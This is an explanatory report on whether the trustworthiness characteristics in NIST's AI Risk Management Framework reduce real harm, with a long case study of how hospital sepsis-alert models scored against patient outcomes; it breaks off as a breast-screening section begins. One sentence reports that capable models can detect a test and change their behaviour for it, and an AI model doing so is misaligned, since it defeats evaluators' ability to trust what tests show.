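# Whether the trustworthiness characteristics of AI systems reduce harm, and how they are measured

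## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that design, deploy or use AI systems, in any sector and for any purpose. Congress called for it in a law of 2020. Much of the guide rests on one sentence in its third chapter, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023): "Approaches which enhance AI trustworthiness can reduce negative AI risks." By trustworthiness NIST means seven properties, or pairs of properties, which it calls characteristics:

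- Valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps doing so without failure for a stated time under stated conditions.
- Safe: under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: the system withstands attacks and unauthorised access, and it keeps working, or fails gently, when something unexpected happens.
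- Accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results.
- Explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for the purpose at hand.
- Privacy-enhanced: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed: the developers and users deal with discrimination and harmful bias, whether it comes from institutions, from data and algorithms, or from human judgement.

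NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other trustworthiness characteristics, and accountability and transparency as related to all of them.

NIST also qualifies the idea, noting that the characteristics can conflict. Privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can in turn affect fairness. An organisation may have to choose between a model that predicts better and one that people can interpret. Few settings call for all seven characteristics, and their relative weight depends on the use. Working on them one by one does not guarantee a trustworthy system, because in NIST's words trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

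That caveat is sensible advice for engineers, but it makes the claim hard to test. If a hospital makes a system more accurate and its patients fare no better, a defender of the claim can always reply that some other characteristic was too weak, so no failure ever counts against the claim. To test it fairly, researchers have to state beforehand which characteristic should improve and which harm should fall.

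### What is supposed to fall

In another chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The usual way to combine them is to multiply. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 and costs that user $500 has an expected loss of 50 cents per user, and so does a fault that affects one user in 100,000 and costs $50,000. Improving a characteristic can reduce either quantity. Better reliability makes a fault rarer, while an emergency stop limits the damage without changing how often the fault occurs.

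Nobody can observe a probability directly, so evidence about risk has to come from harm, meaning the adverse effects that people actually experience from a system's use. Outcome measures count these effects, such as deaths, missed cancers, crashes and wrongful investigations.

Read literally, the claim that trustworthiness characteristics "can reduce" harm is weak, since a single case in which a more reliable system hurt fewer people would make it true. An organisation that spends money on better scores is relying on the stronger claim that a better score predictably means less harm. The claim is nearly true by definition if it is about the characteristics themselves, because a system that is safe in NIST's sense does not endanger life or health under the defined conditions. But organisations see only a score from a certain test on a certain date, so the empirical question is whether people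 are harmed less when the score improves.

### Four links between a score and less harm

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) applies safety engineers' terms for this path to AI. An attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its parts, such as how a lending model's approvals are spread across social groups. A criterion is the threshold that separates acceptable from unacceptable values. One common rule of thumb is that the selection rate of a disadvantaged group should be at least 80% of the rate of the most advantaged group. When the attribute breaches the criterion, there is a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm. The harm occurs later, when a person who should have had a loan does not get one. A hazard does not always lead to harm, because a skewed lending model harms no applicants if no bank uses it.

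Getting from a better measurement to less harm takes four links, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

*The measure captures the property.* Researchers call this construct validity. Establishing it requires an argument about what the measure means, backed by comparison with other signs of the same property. Good statistics do not help if the quantity was badly chosen. *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2025), a paper written for NIST, says that a measure of bias may need quite different ingredients in hiring than in agriculture or home robotics, because the human factors differ. NIST itself warns that metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, and that institutions may build into them things unrelated to the underlying impact.

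*The property holds in real use.* A system that performs well on data from the hospital where its developers built it may do worse in another town, or in the same hospital three years later. The evidence for this link comes from external validation, which means testing the system on people, places or periods other than those its developers used. NIST asks for external validation in its discussion of accuracy, along with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use.

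*People and institutions respond in ways that let the characteristic reduce harm.* A correct warning prevents no harm if a nurse dismisses it. People can also trust a system too much. They may assume that AI systems work well in all settings and, as NIST notes, often see them as more objective than humans, whether or not they are. Only data on people using the system at work can show how they respond. These data can come from a trial or from field testing, in which ordinary people use a system for realistic tasks.

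*No new harm cancels the gain.* This link is the easiest to forget, because researchers who measure a gain often have no reason to look for other harms. The evidence is a count of harms that includes those the improvement was not meant to affect, broken down by group and totaled across all uses.

A hypothetical example shows how the last two links can undo a real technical improvement. Software drafts dosing instructions for a chain of pharmacies, and pharmacists check the drafts. The number of wrong instructions that reach patients is then

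number of drafts × error rate × share of errors that the pharmacists miss.

In the first year, the software writes 100,000 drafts, 2% of them wrong, and the pharmacists miss one error in five. That makes 2,000 wrong drafts, of which 400 reach patients as wrong instructions. The developer then halves the error rate to 1%. If nothing else changes, the number of wrong instructions that reach patients also halves, to 200.

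The error rate can halve, however, without reducing the number of wrong drafts that reach patients. If the better score leads the chain to use the software for twice as many instructions, there are again 2,000 wrong drafts, and 400 reach patients. If the volume stays at 100,000 but the pharmacists grow less watchful because they see bad drafts half as often, and miss two errors in five, then 400 of the 1,000 wrong drafts reach patients. If both things happen, 800 reach patients, twice as many as before the improvement.

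Whether the doubled use is bad news depends on how the extra 100,000 instructions were handled before, which the software's records do not show. If pharmacists used to handle them alone and let 300 errors through, then patients used to receive 700 wrong instructions from both sources together and now receive 400, which is a gain. If the extra instructions are new business, patients still receive 400 wrong instructions, as they did before, and there is no gain. NIST lists the lack of such a human baseline among the difficulties of measuring AI risk, and adds that baselines are hard to set up systematically because AI systems do different tasks from humans and do them differently.

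### The common accuracy scores

Many trustworthiness claims come down to a handful of accuracy scores, and most of these come from one small table. Suppose the same pharmacies try out a second system, which flags dangerous prescriptions. Of 10,000 prescriptions, 100 are in fact dangerous. (The numbers are again invented.)

| | System flags it | System passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
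| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of dangerous prescriptions that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prescriptions that it flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Even with these respectable rates, most of the alarms the pharmacist sees are false. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged prescriptions that are truly dangerous, is 80 of 575, or about 14%. People learn to dismiss alarms when roughly six in seven are false.

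The reason is that dangerous prescriptions are rare. If the system kept the same two rates at a clinic where 10% of prescriptions are dangerous, 10,000 prescriptions would produce 800 true alarms and 450 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 64%. So a positive predictive value measured at one site may be a poor guide to what users experience at another, even when the system is equally good at both. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide. The system in the table gets just under 95% of cases right, while a system that never flagged anything would get 99% right.

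Many systems give a score between 0 and 1 and let the user choose the score that triggers an alarm. Calibration measures how closely these scores match actual frequencies. Among all prescriptions with a score of 0.2, for example, about 20% should turn out to be dangerous. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prescription gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If two dangerous prescriptions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are four possible pairs of one dangerous and one harmless prescription. The dangerous one scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

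The AUC depends only on the ranking. Halving all four scores leaves it at 0.75 but may ruin the calibration. The AUC also averages over every possible alarm level, while a pharmacy uses only one, so two systems with equal AUCs can produce very different numbers of false alarms and missed dangers in daily use. None of these measures includes what the pharmacist did next or what happened to the patient.

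### What each kind of study can show

NIST calls the technical checks behind a trustworthiness claim TEVV, short for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system was built to its specification, and validation checks whether it serves its intended use. TEVV methods range from quickly testing a system on stored data to observing it in operation, and they differ greatly in how many of the four links they cover.

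To get a benchmark score, the developer runs the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers and counts the mistakes. The test is cheap and repeatable, and it shows how the system does on those cases. People also use the score as a proxy for harm, which is harder to measure. With the most capable models, even the result on the test cases is in some doubt, because *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it.

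External validation repeats the count on new people or at new sites, so it covers the second link, but it still leaves out the user. Tests with users at least partly cover the third link. In field testing, one of three kinds of test that NIST's ARIA pilot programme tried, evaluators can watch people misread a correct answer or accept a wrong one, though the stakes for those people are usually lower than in real life.

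All these studies examine the system or its use. Stronger designs count outcomes, and they are ranked by how well they can rule out other explanations. The simplest is a before-and-after comparison of medication injuries in the year before the pharmacies installed the flagging system and the year after. If the chain also hired more pharmacists around the same time, this comparison can't be used to separate the effects of the two changes.

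A comparison group helps with this, since a change that affects every pharmacy will also show up in those without the system. But selection can bias the comparison, because organisations that volunteer for a new practice tend to differ from the rest already. Lane gives the example of LEED, an American standard for green buildings. The companies that helped to develop it and adopted it early were probably unlike other companies, so a simple comparison of the two groups would make the standard look more effective than it was. Good studies of this type adjust for the differences they measure, but unmeasured differences can still bias the result.

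A randomised trial removes the problem by choosing at random who gets the system. With enough participants, the groups are alike in everything else, measured or not, so the system is the only plausible cause of a difference in outcomes. Lane calls such trials the gold standard for judging an intervention, but says they are not always possible.

Trials also have weaknesses. They are poor at detecting rare harm. If a fault injures one user in 10,000 and a repair halves that rate, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would average one injury without the repair and half an injury with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. For harm that rare, a careful comparison over millions of ordinary uses is better evidence than any affordable trial. A trial in one country's clinics may also fail to predict the effect in another's. And a trial measures only the outcomes its designers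 chose, so how well it covers the fourth link depends on those choices.

### How far existing measures reach

Most published measures of responsible AI are near the bottom of this ranking. Rismani and colleagues searched the computing literature for measures that claim to assess whether an AI system lives up to ethical principles. They screened 1,618 papers, which they found by searching two large databases for papers from January 2017 to August 2023 and adding others from citations and experts' suggestions. They kept 257 papers, which contained 791 separate measures. For each measure, they recorded the part of the system it measures, the attribute, any stated criterion, and the hazard and harm it might signal.

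Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. That leaves about a tenth for the remaining seven principles on the reviewers' list, which include dignity, responsibility and the avoidance of harm. Of all the measures, 57.3% target the model, 42.6% its output and 25.4% the interaction between the output and the user. (A measure can count under more than one heading.) The fairness measures are even more concentrated on the model and its output, with 87.5% targeting one or the other. Fairness also has several competing definitions, so the large number of measures does not mean researchers agree on what to measure.

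Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion. Without one, a measurement cannot signal a hazard, because nobody has decided, for example, whether a fairness gap of seven percentage points is too large. Even the stated criteria were often vague, such as the requirement that a good explanation be "stable". The reviewers found no paper that discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although many of the harms in question build up slowly.

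The most important result for NIST's claim is that Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anybody had empirically traced a measurement of a system component to harm that users later experienced. They illustrate the gap with the HONEST score, the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. A high score signals a hazard, but it does not measure how many people read those sentences or how the sentences affected them.

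Such evidence may still exist elsewhere, because the reviewers searched only computing venues for papers that propose measures, and they excluded systems with a physical body. Their search would have missed a clinical trial in a medical journal or a study of self-driving cars. Their list of principles only partly matches NIST's seven characteristics, and they acknowledge that assigning a measure to a hazard or a harm took judgement. The review does establish that the people who invent these measures have generally not checked them against harm. Anyone who wants that check has to look in fields where people were already counting injuries, diagnoses or wrongful decisions for other reasons.

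A second review, *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion. It searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences for the word "trustworthiness". The word occurred in 241 papers, but only 43 defined, measured or modelled trustworthiness in a way that met the review's conditions. Those 43 often gave technical precision priority over the social setting in which people use the systems. With so few papers, the finding describes two research communities more than the whole field, although one would expect these communities to care most about the social setting.

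Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe the general problem as a difference between outputs and outcomes. Outputs include benchmark scores, refusal rates, fairness metrics and the results of red teaming (testing in which people try to make a system fail), and they describe a system under controlled conditions. Outcomes are the effects of its deployment on people and institutions over time. Papakonstantinou and colleagues are arguing for independent certification, but the distinction does not depend on that remedy. They also note that the United States has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, in contrast to aviation and medicines. Outcome measures are hard to obtain when nobody has to report harm.

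### The framework's own record

In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), the fourth chapter of its framework, NIST leaves evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to "future NIST activities". These are to include ways to measure "bottom-line improvements in the trustworthiness of AI systems". In the meantime, NIST encourages organisations to check for themselves whether the framework has improved their handling of risk. The chapter lists nine benefits that users can expect, among them better documentation, clearer decisions on whether to launch a system, a stronger organisational culture and more capacity for TEVV. All nine concern what organisations know and how they work, alone or with others, and none is a drop in the number of people harmed.

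The companion plan, NIST's *AI RMF Roadmap* (2023), promised work with experts in programme evaluation to find out how the framework performs in use. Lane's paper applies programme evaluation to a related question, the effect of AI standards. It reports that no formal or shared method exists for measuring that effect, and it sketches a possible method using before-and-after data and comparison groups. It proposes measuring innovation and public trust, which NIST gives as the goals of AI standards. Trust is an unreliable measure of trustworthiness, since people can trust a system that harms them. Even a full evaluation of this kind could produce good results without testing the claim about harm.

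In August 2026, NIST released a draft of its TEVV-Athlon Framework. The framework gives organisations a four-stage method for building evaluations around their own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests, according to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards. Tests designed for a particular use should help with the first two links, but finding out whether their results predict harm would still require a separate study.

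The framework is under revision. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, instructs the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Of the seven characteristics, fairness is most closely related to this instruction, because NIST's 2023 text describes it as a concern for "equality and equity".

On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) announced a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, and asked for public comment. SI stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses for much more than machines far beyond human ability. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from November, applies it to cyberattacks on present-day systems and to harm from misuse and malfunction, and the agency's general topic page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The new guide's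 emblem includes the four activities, govern, map, measure and manage, around which NIST organised the 2023 guide. Until NIST completes the revision, version 1.0 remains the finished text, and the claim and the seven characteristics quoted above come from it.

The framework is voluntary for American organisations, but the European Union has turned similar characteristics into legal duties. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, transparency and human oversight. Providers must also monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents, which over time could supply some of the outcome data that the United States lacks. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing in July 2026, say such duties already apply to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk and will apply to high-risk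 systems from August 2026. The Act as passed set that date, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone it.

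## Hospital sepsis alerts whose accuracy did not carry over

Hospitals already record who dies and when each patient gets each drug, so they are a good place to look for comparisons between a system's score and what later happened to people. Rismani and colleagues did not find such comparisons in the computing literature, but there is a long record of them for software that warns of sepsis.

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is responsible for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Antibiotics and fluids can save patients, but the early symptoms are vague. Each hour of delay is associated with about 4% more deaths, according to earlier research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* by Dutta,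 McMurry and colleagues (2026). A system that spotted sepsis a few hours before doctors did could therefore prevent deaths.

### A target made of doctors' decisions

The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the electronic record software that Epic Systems sells to a large share of American hospitals. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model gives each adult inpatient a score from 0 to 100. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts about the patient into a probability. It penalises large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The facts include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic set the weights using data from three health systems, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

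Hundreds of hospitals adopted this version. Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic counted 731 hospitals in 95 organisations using the rebuilt version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

To set the weights, a developer needs a target for the model, which consists of past patients labeled as cases or non-cases, with an onset time for each case. Karandeep Singh, a University of Michigan physician who helped evaluate the first version, explains in Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted every hospital stay billed as sepsis as a case. Epic dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

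Both choices weaken construct validity. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness may count as sepsis in one place and not in another. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may have no sepsis code, and the model is then trained to classify that patient as not having sepsis. The choice of onset time weakens validity more, because the model is trained to predict a doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

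The model's inputs also included antibiotics, which adds to the problem. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. At a quarter past two, the order is in the record and the patient's score goes up. If the hospital later bills the stay as sepsis, the higher score looks like a correct prediction, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the data the model uses to predict it.

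### The alarms at Michigan

Epic reported in its documentation that the first version of its sepsis model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021, Singh and other researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63 when they replaced the billing-based definition of sepsis with clinical criteria close to those that federal health agencies use and counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis.

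At the hospital's alert level, a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%) and raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18% of all stays). The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

Of the 6,971 alerts, 6,128 (88%) were false. Staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they looked only at the first alert for each patient. Most of the correct alerts were of little use because the patient was already getting timely treatment. Only 183 alerts, or about one in 38, identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

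Singh told Malcom that the disagreement with Epic was over the definition and timing of sepsis, and did not accuse the company of calculation errors. A later study at the same hospital makes it unlikely that the fall from around 0.8 to 0.63 came from applying a model built on other hospitals' patients to Michigan's.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) computed the model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They changed only the time after which they ignored the model's scores.

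| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first order suggesting suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row are for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor placed one of these orders before the patient formally met the criteria. Before the order was placed, the model did no better than chance.

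With the generous cut-off, the model scored higher on Michigan's patients than on Epic's own test data, so the change in patients does not explain its lower scores. The AUC depended on which moment the evaluator chose as the cut-off, and it was lowest at the moment that matters to a doctor.

Label leakage explains only part of the drop, because the record also holds less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. When they moved the cut-off from the time patients met the sepsis criteria to the time of the first order, the comparison model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If having less early data lowered the AUC of Epic's model by the same 0.09, it explains over half of that model's 0.15 loss, and clinicians' orders explain the rest.

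### Other hospitals, other scores

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports similar findings from an earlier test at five Colorado hospitals, which compared Epic's model with an existing warning score. One of the authors worked for Epic. Judged against billing codes, Epic's model had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the existing score, and 44% of its alerts were correct. That share was high largely because sepsis was common, occurring in 18% of stays. But the model's score reached the alert level a median of seven hours after the first lactate test. The model did not run in the hospitals' emergency departments, which may account for some of the delay.

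The model's accuracy also varied across the nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues examined in 2023, with an AUC ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the AUC was lower where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, so the model was less accurate in the hospitals with the most to gain from a warning.

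*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 studies and 2.3 million patients across all of Epic's prediction tools, including those for readmission and missed appointments. Its pooled AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model comes from three studies with 922,754 patients in total: the two from Michigan and the one by Lyons and colleagues. The Michigan studies overlap in time, so the pooled figure counts some hospital stays twice. It includes Kamran and colleagues' AUC of 0.62 but not their 0.47. Chance explains almost none of the variation between sites, so 0.65 is a poor forecast of the model's AUC at any particular hospital.

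Epic replied that the studies had largely tested its first-generation models. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients and pointed to an independent validation in *JAMA Network Open*. The reply is fair but incomplete, because the old model was still widely used in 2025.

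A sepsis model can also keep its accuracy at a new health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke University's Sepsis Watch on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system and got AUCs from 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites.

### The current model

The validation Epic cited, by Wong and colleagues, covers 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems: Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. For this version, Epic replaced the billing target with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, and each health system retuned the model on its own past patients before switching it on.

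The new model beat the old one everywhere, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis were counted. In the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that sign. By this test, Epic has fixed much of the problem that Kamran and colleagues found.

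When Wong and colleagues set the alert level at each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the alerts were false. MetroHealth had the best AUC, at 0.92, and 20% of its alerts were correct. Oregon had a lower AUC, at 0.85, but 26% of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there. To catch one case that will develop within the next 12 hours, staff have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

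The measure of sepsis also depends on doctors' decisions. Under the study's Sepsis-3 rules, a patient counts as a case only if somebody ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave antibiotics. The count therefore misses patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and they are the ones an alert could help most. The alerts were also live during the study, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics could help make the patient count as a case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis was no more frequent than before the switch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

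Dutta and colleagues avoided the second difficulty by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the new model on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham in Boston and evaluated its scores against three official definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, even though the model and the patients were the same.

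The choice of patients mattered even more. By the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted to hospital from the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Few of those patients had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the sick ones, so including them raises the AUC. For a hospital that wants alerts on its wards, 0.75 is the more relevant figure.

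### Whether patients did better

None of these accuracy studies can show an effect on survival, and Wong and colleagues say they did not design theirs to do so. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared outcomes in two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced a vendor's alert. The model was less accurate there than the vendor had reported. With the alert, children with sepsis got their first dose of fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average, and the mean time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change on the border of statistical significance. Of the children with sepsis, 45 of 741 died within 30 days before the alert was introduced and 52 of 1,114 after, a difference that could be due to chance.

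Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. In this before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower once the alerts were on. But the researchers had identified patients by billing codes, and a hospital that starts a sepsis campaign finds more mild cases. If 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die one year, its death rate is 20%. If the next year it has the same number of cases and deaths but also labels 50 mild cases, one of whom dies, the rate falls to 14% even though no additional lives were saved.

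The best-known result in favour of sepsis alerts comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), used at Johns Hopkins. Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, call this rare prospective evidence that an alert can improve outcomes.

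But every patient in the comparison had an alert. The patients differed in how clinicians responded, and clinicians do not respond at random. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 flagged patients, half have obvious sepsis and half have an unclear diagnosis. However quickly clinicians respond, 10% of the patients with obvious sepsis die, as do 20% of the others. Clinicians promptly answer 80% of the alerts for obvious cases and 30% of those for unclear ones.

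- Promptly answered: 400 obvious and 150 confusing cases, with 40 + 30 = 70 deaths among 550 patients, or 12.7%.
- Not promptly answered: 100 obvious and 350 confusing cases, with 10 + 70 = 80 deaths among 450 patients, or 17.8%.

A gap of five percentage points could appear even if the alert saved nobody. The bias could also make the alert look less effective than it is, if clinicians respond fastest for the patients who look closest to death. Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but they could not adjust for what a doctor saw at the bedside and did not write down. The reported gain of almost two hours in the time to antibiotics is also open to doubt, because a doctor confirms an alert and orders antibiotics on the same suspicion. For such reasons, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026)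 treats the TREWS figure as an association and not as an effect.

In one emergency department in Thailand, Kijpaisalratana and colleagues ran a cluster-randomised trial, assigning groups of patients rather than individuals to a machine-learning alert or to standard care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour of triage with the alert, against 60% without it, or one more patient treated within the hour for every 12 or 13. Because the trial was randomised, this is good evidence that staff responded to the alert. However, time to antibiotics is a proxy measure, and it can improve when doctors give antibiotics more readily to everyone, including people who do not need them.

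MetroHealth randomised 598 patients and also sent its alerts to a pharmacist. The time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. If an hour's delay means 4% more deaths, saving 42 minutes should mean about 3% fewer. Where 10% of patients with sepsis die, that would lower the rate to about 9.7%, or three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. A trial would need about 180,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting so small a change. The MetroHealth patients who had the alert spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, 24.1 days against 22.5. That benefit is larger than expected from a 42-minute saving, and it comes from one hospital, so the result needs to be replicated.

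*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, by Arabi and colleagues, reports the largest of these randomised trials to count deaths. The trial covered about 60,000 patients in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, and each ward was randomly assigned a date to start seeing alerts. The alerts used qSOFA, a simple rule that fires when two of three signs (breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state) are abnormal, rather than machine learning. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days with screening than without it, HealthDay reports in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), and staff ordered more lactate tests and fluids. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the analysis had to separate the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

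Wong and colleagues rank Epic's new model above qSOFA for accuracy, but qSOFA, the cruder tool, has stronger evidence that it saves lives. One likely reason is the hospitals' procedures for responding to its alerts. According to NEJM Clinician, the alert went to both the nurse and the doctor, who were trained to respond and expected to acknowledge it and document what they did.

There is still little randomised evidence on how machine-learning alerts affect deaths. Taj and colleagues searched for studies of AI systems in live use on general wards and in emergency care up to the end of May 2026. They found two estimates of how sepsis alerts affected mortality, both from non-randomised studies. A wider review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, lists one controlled study by Shimabukuro and colleagues that found lower mortality,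 and one by Scott and colleagues that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes.

A trial published in June 2026 tested an AI system that gave doctors feedback on how well they followed the official steps of sepsis care. The system is not a detection alert, but the trial shows that a tool can improve the process of care without measurably improving outcomes. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, with no significant effect on deaths within 30 days. The trial had only 301 patients, so it could have missed a worthwhile benefit.

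### What local validation can repair

Nearly all researchers who test these models advise hospitals to run a model silently on their own patients before letting it alert anyone. How much this helps depends on whether the problem is the model's accuracy or how staff respond to its alerts.

Local testing helps most where accuracy does not hold up in real use, as in the nine hospitals that Lyons and colleagues studied. The hospital with an AUC of 0.54 would have learned from a silent run that its alerts were little better than chance. Retuning can then recover some accuracy. Hospitals also need local data to set a sensible alert level, because the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four systems that tested the new model.

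Small hospitals will struggle to retune the model because Epic recommends using at least 35,000 visits. The two smallest hospitals in the Boston study had 11,215 visits between them in five and a half months, so each would need almost three years to collect enough. By the strictest definition, those 11,215 visits included 19 cases of sepsis.

At Michigan the model's reported accuracy did not carry over, and a local test helps with that problem only if it measures the right thing. The hospital could have run the original model without showing staff its alerts, counted scores from the whole stay and reported an AUC of 0.87. Its researchers found the fault because they used a clinical definition of sepsis and counted only scores from before the doctors acted. Even a careful local test is limited by gaps in its definition of sepsis, so it cannot count patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

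In Colorado, many doctors had already ordered tests by the time the model's alerts came, which left little room for improvement at the third link. A silent run can reveal that delay, but it cannot show how staff will respond to an early alert. In the two children's emergency departments, treatment came slightly sooner once the alert was on, though other changes over those years may have contributed. The Thai trial supports the third link as far as the first dose of antibiotics, but the effect on deaths is unknown.

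The fourth link has had the least attention. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead to needless antibiotics and draw staff away from patients who have sepsis. Accuracy tests do not measure these harms. A hospital group could find out whether its patients benefit on balance by switching the alerts on ward by ward in random order and counting deaths and side effects, as the Saudi hospitals did.

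## Breast-screening AI tested against missed cancers

Breast screening has stronger evidence than sepsis alerts, for which most studies measured accuracy and few counted deaths. A Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tests whether a reliable score leads to less harm. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. They chose the main outcome in advance: the number of cancers that surfaced after screening had missed them.

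### How the score decides who looks

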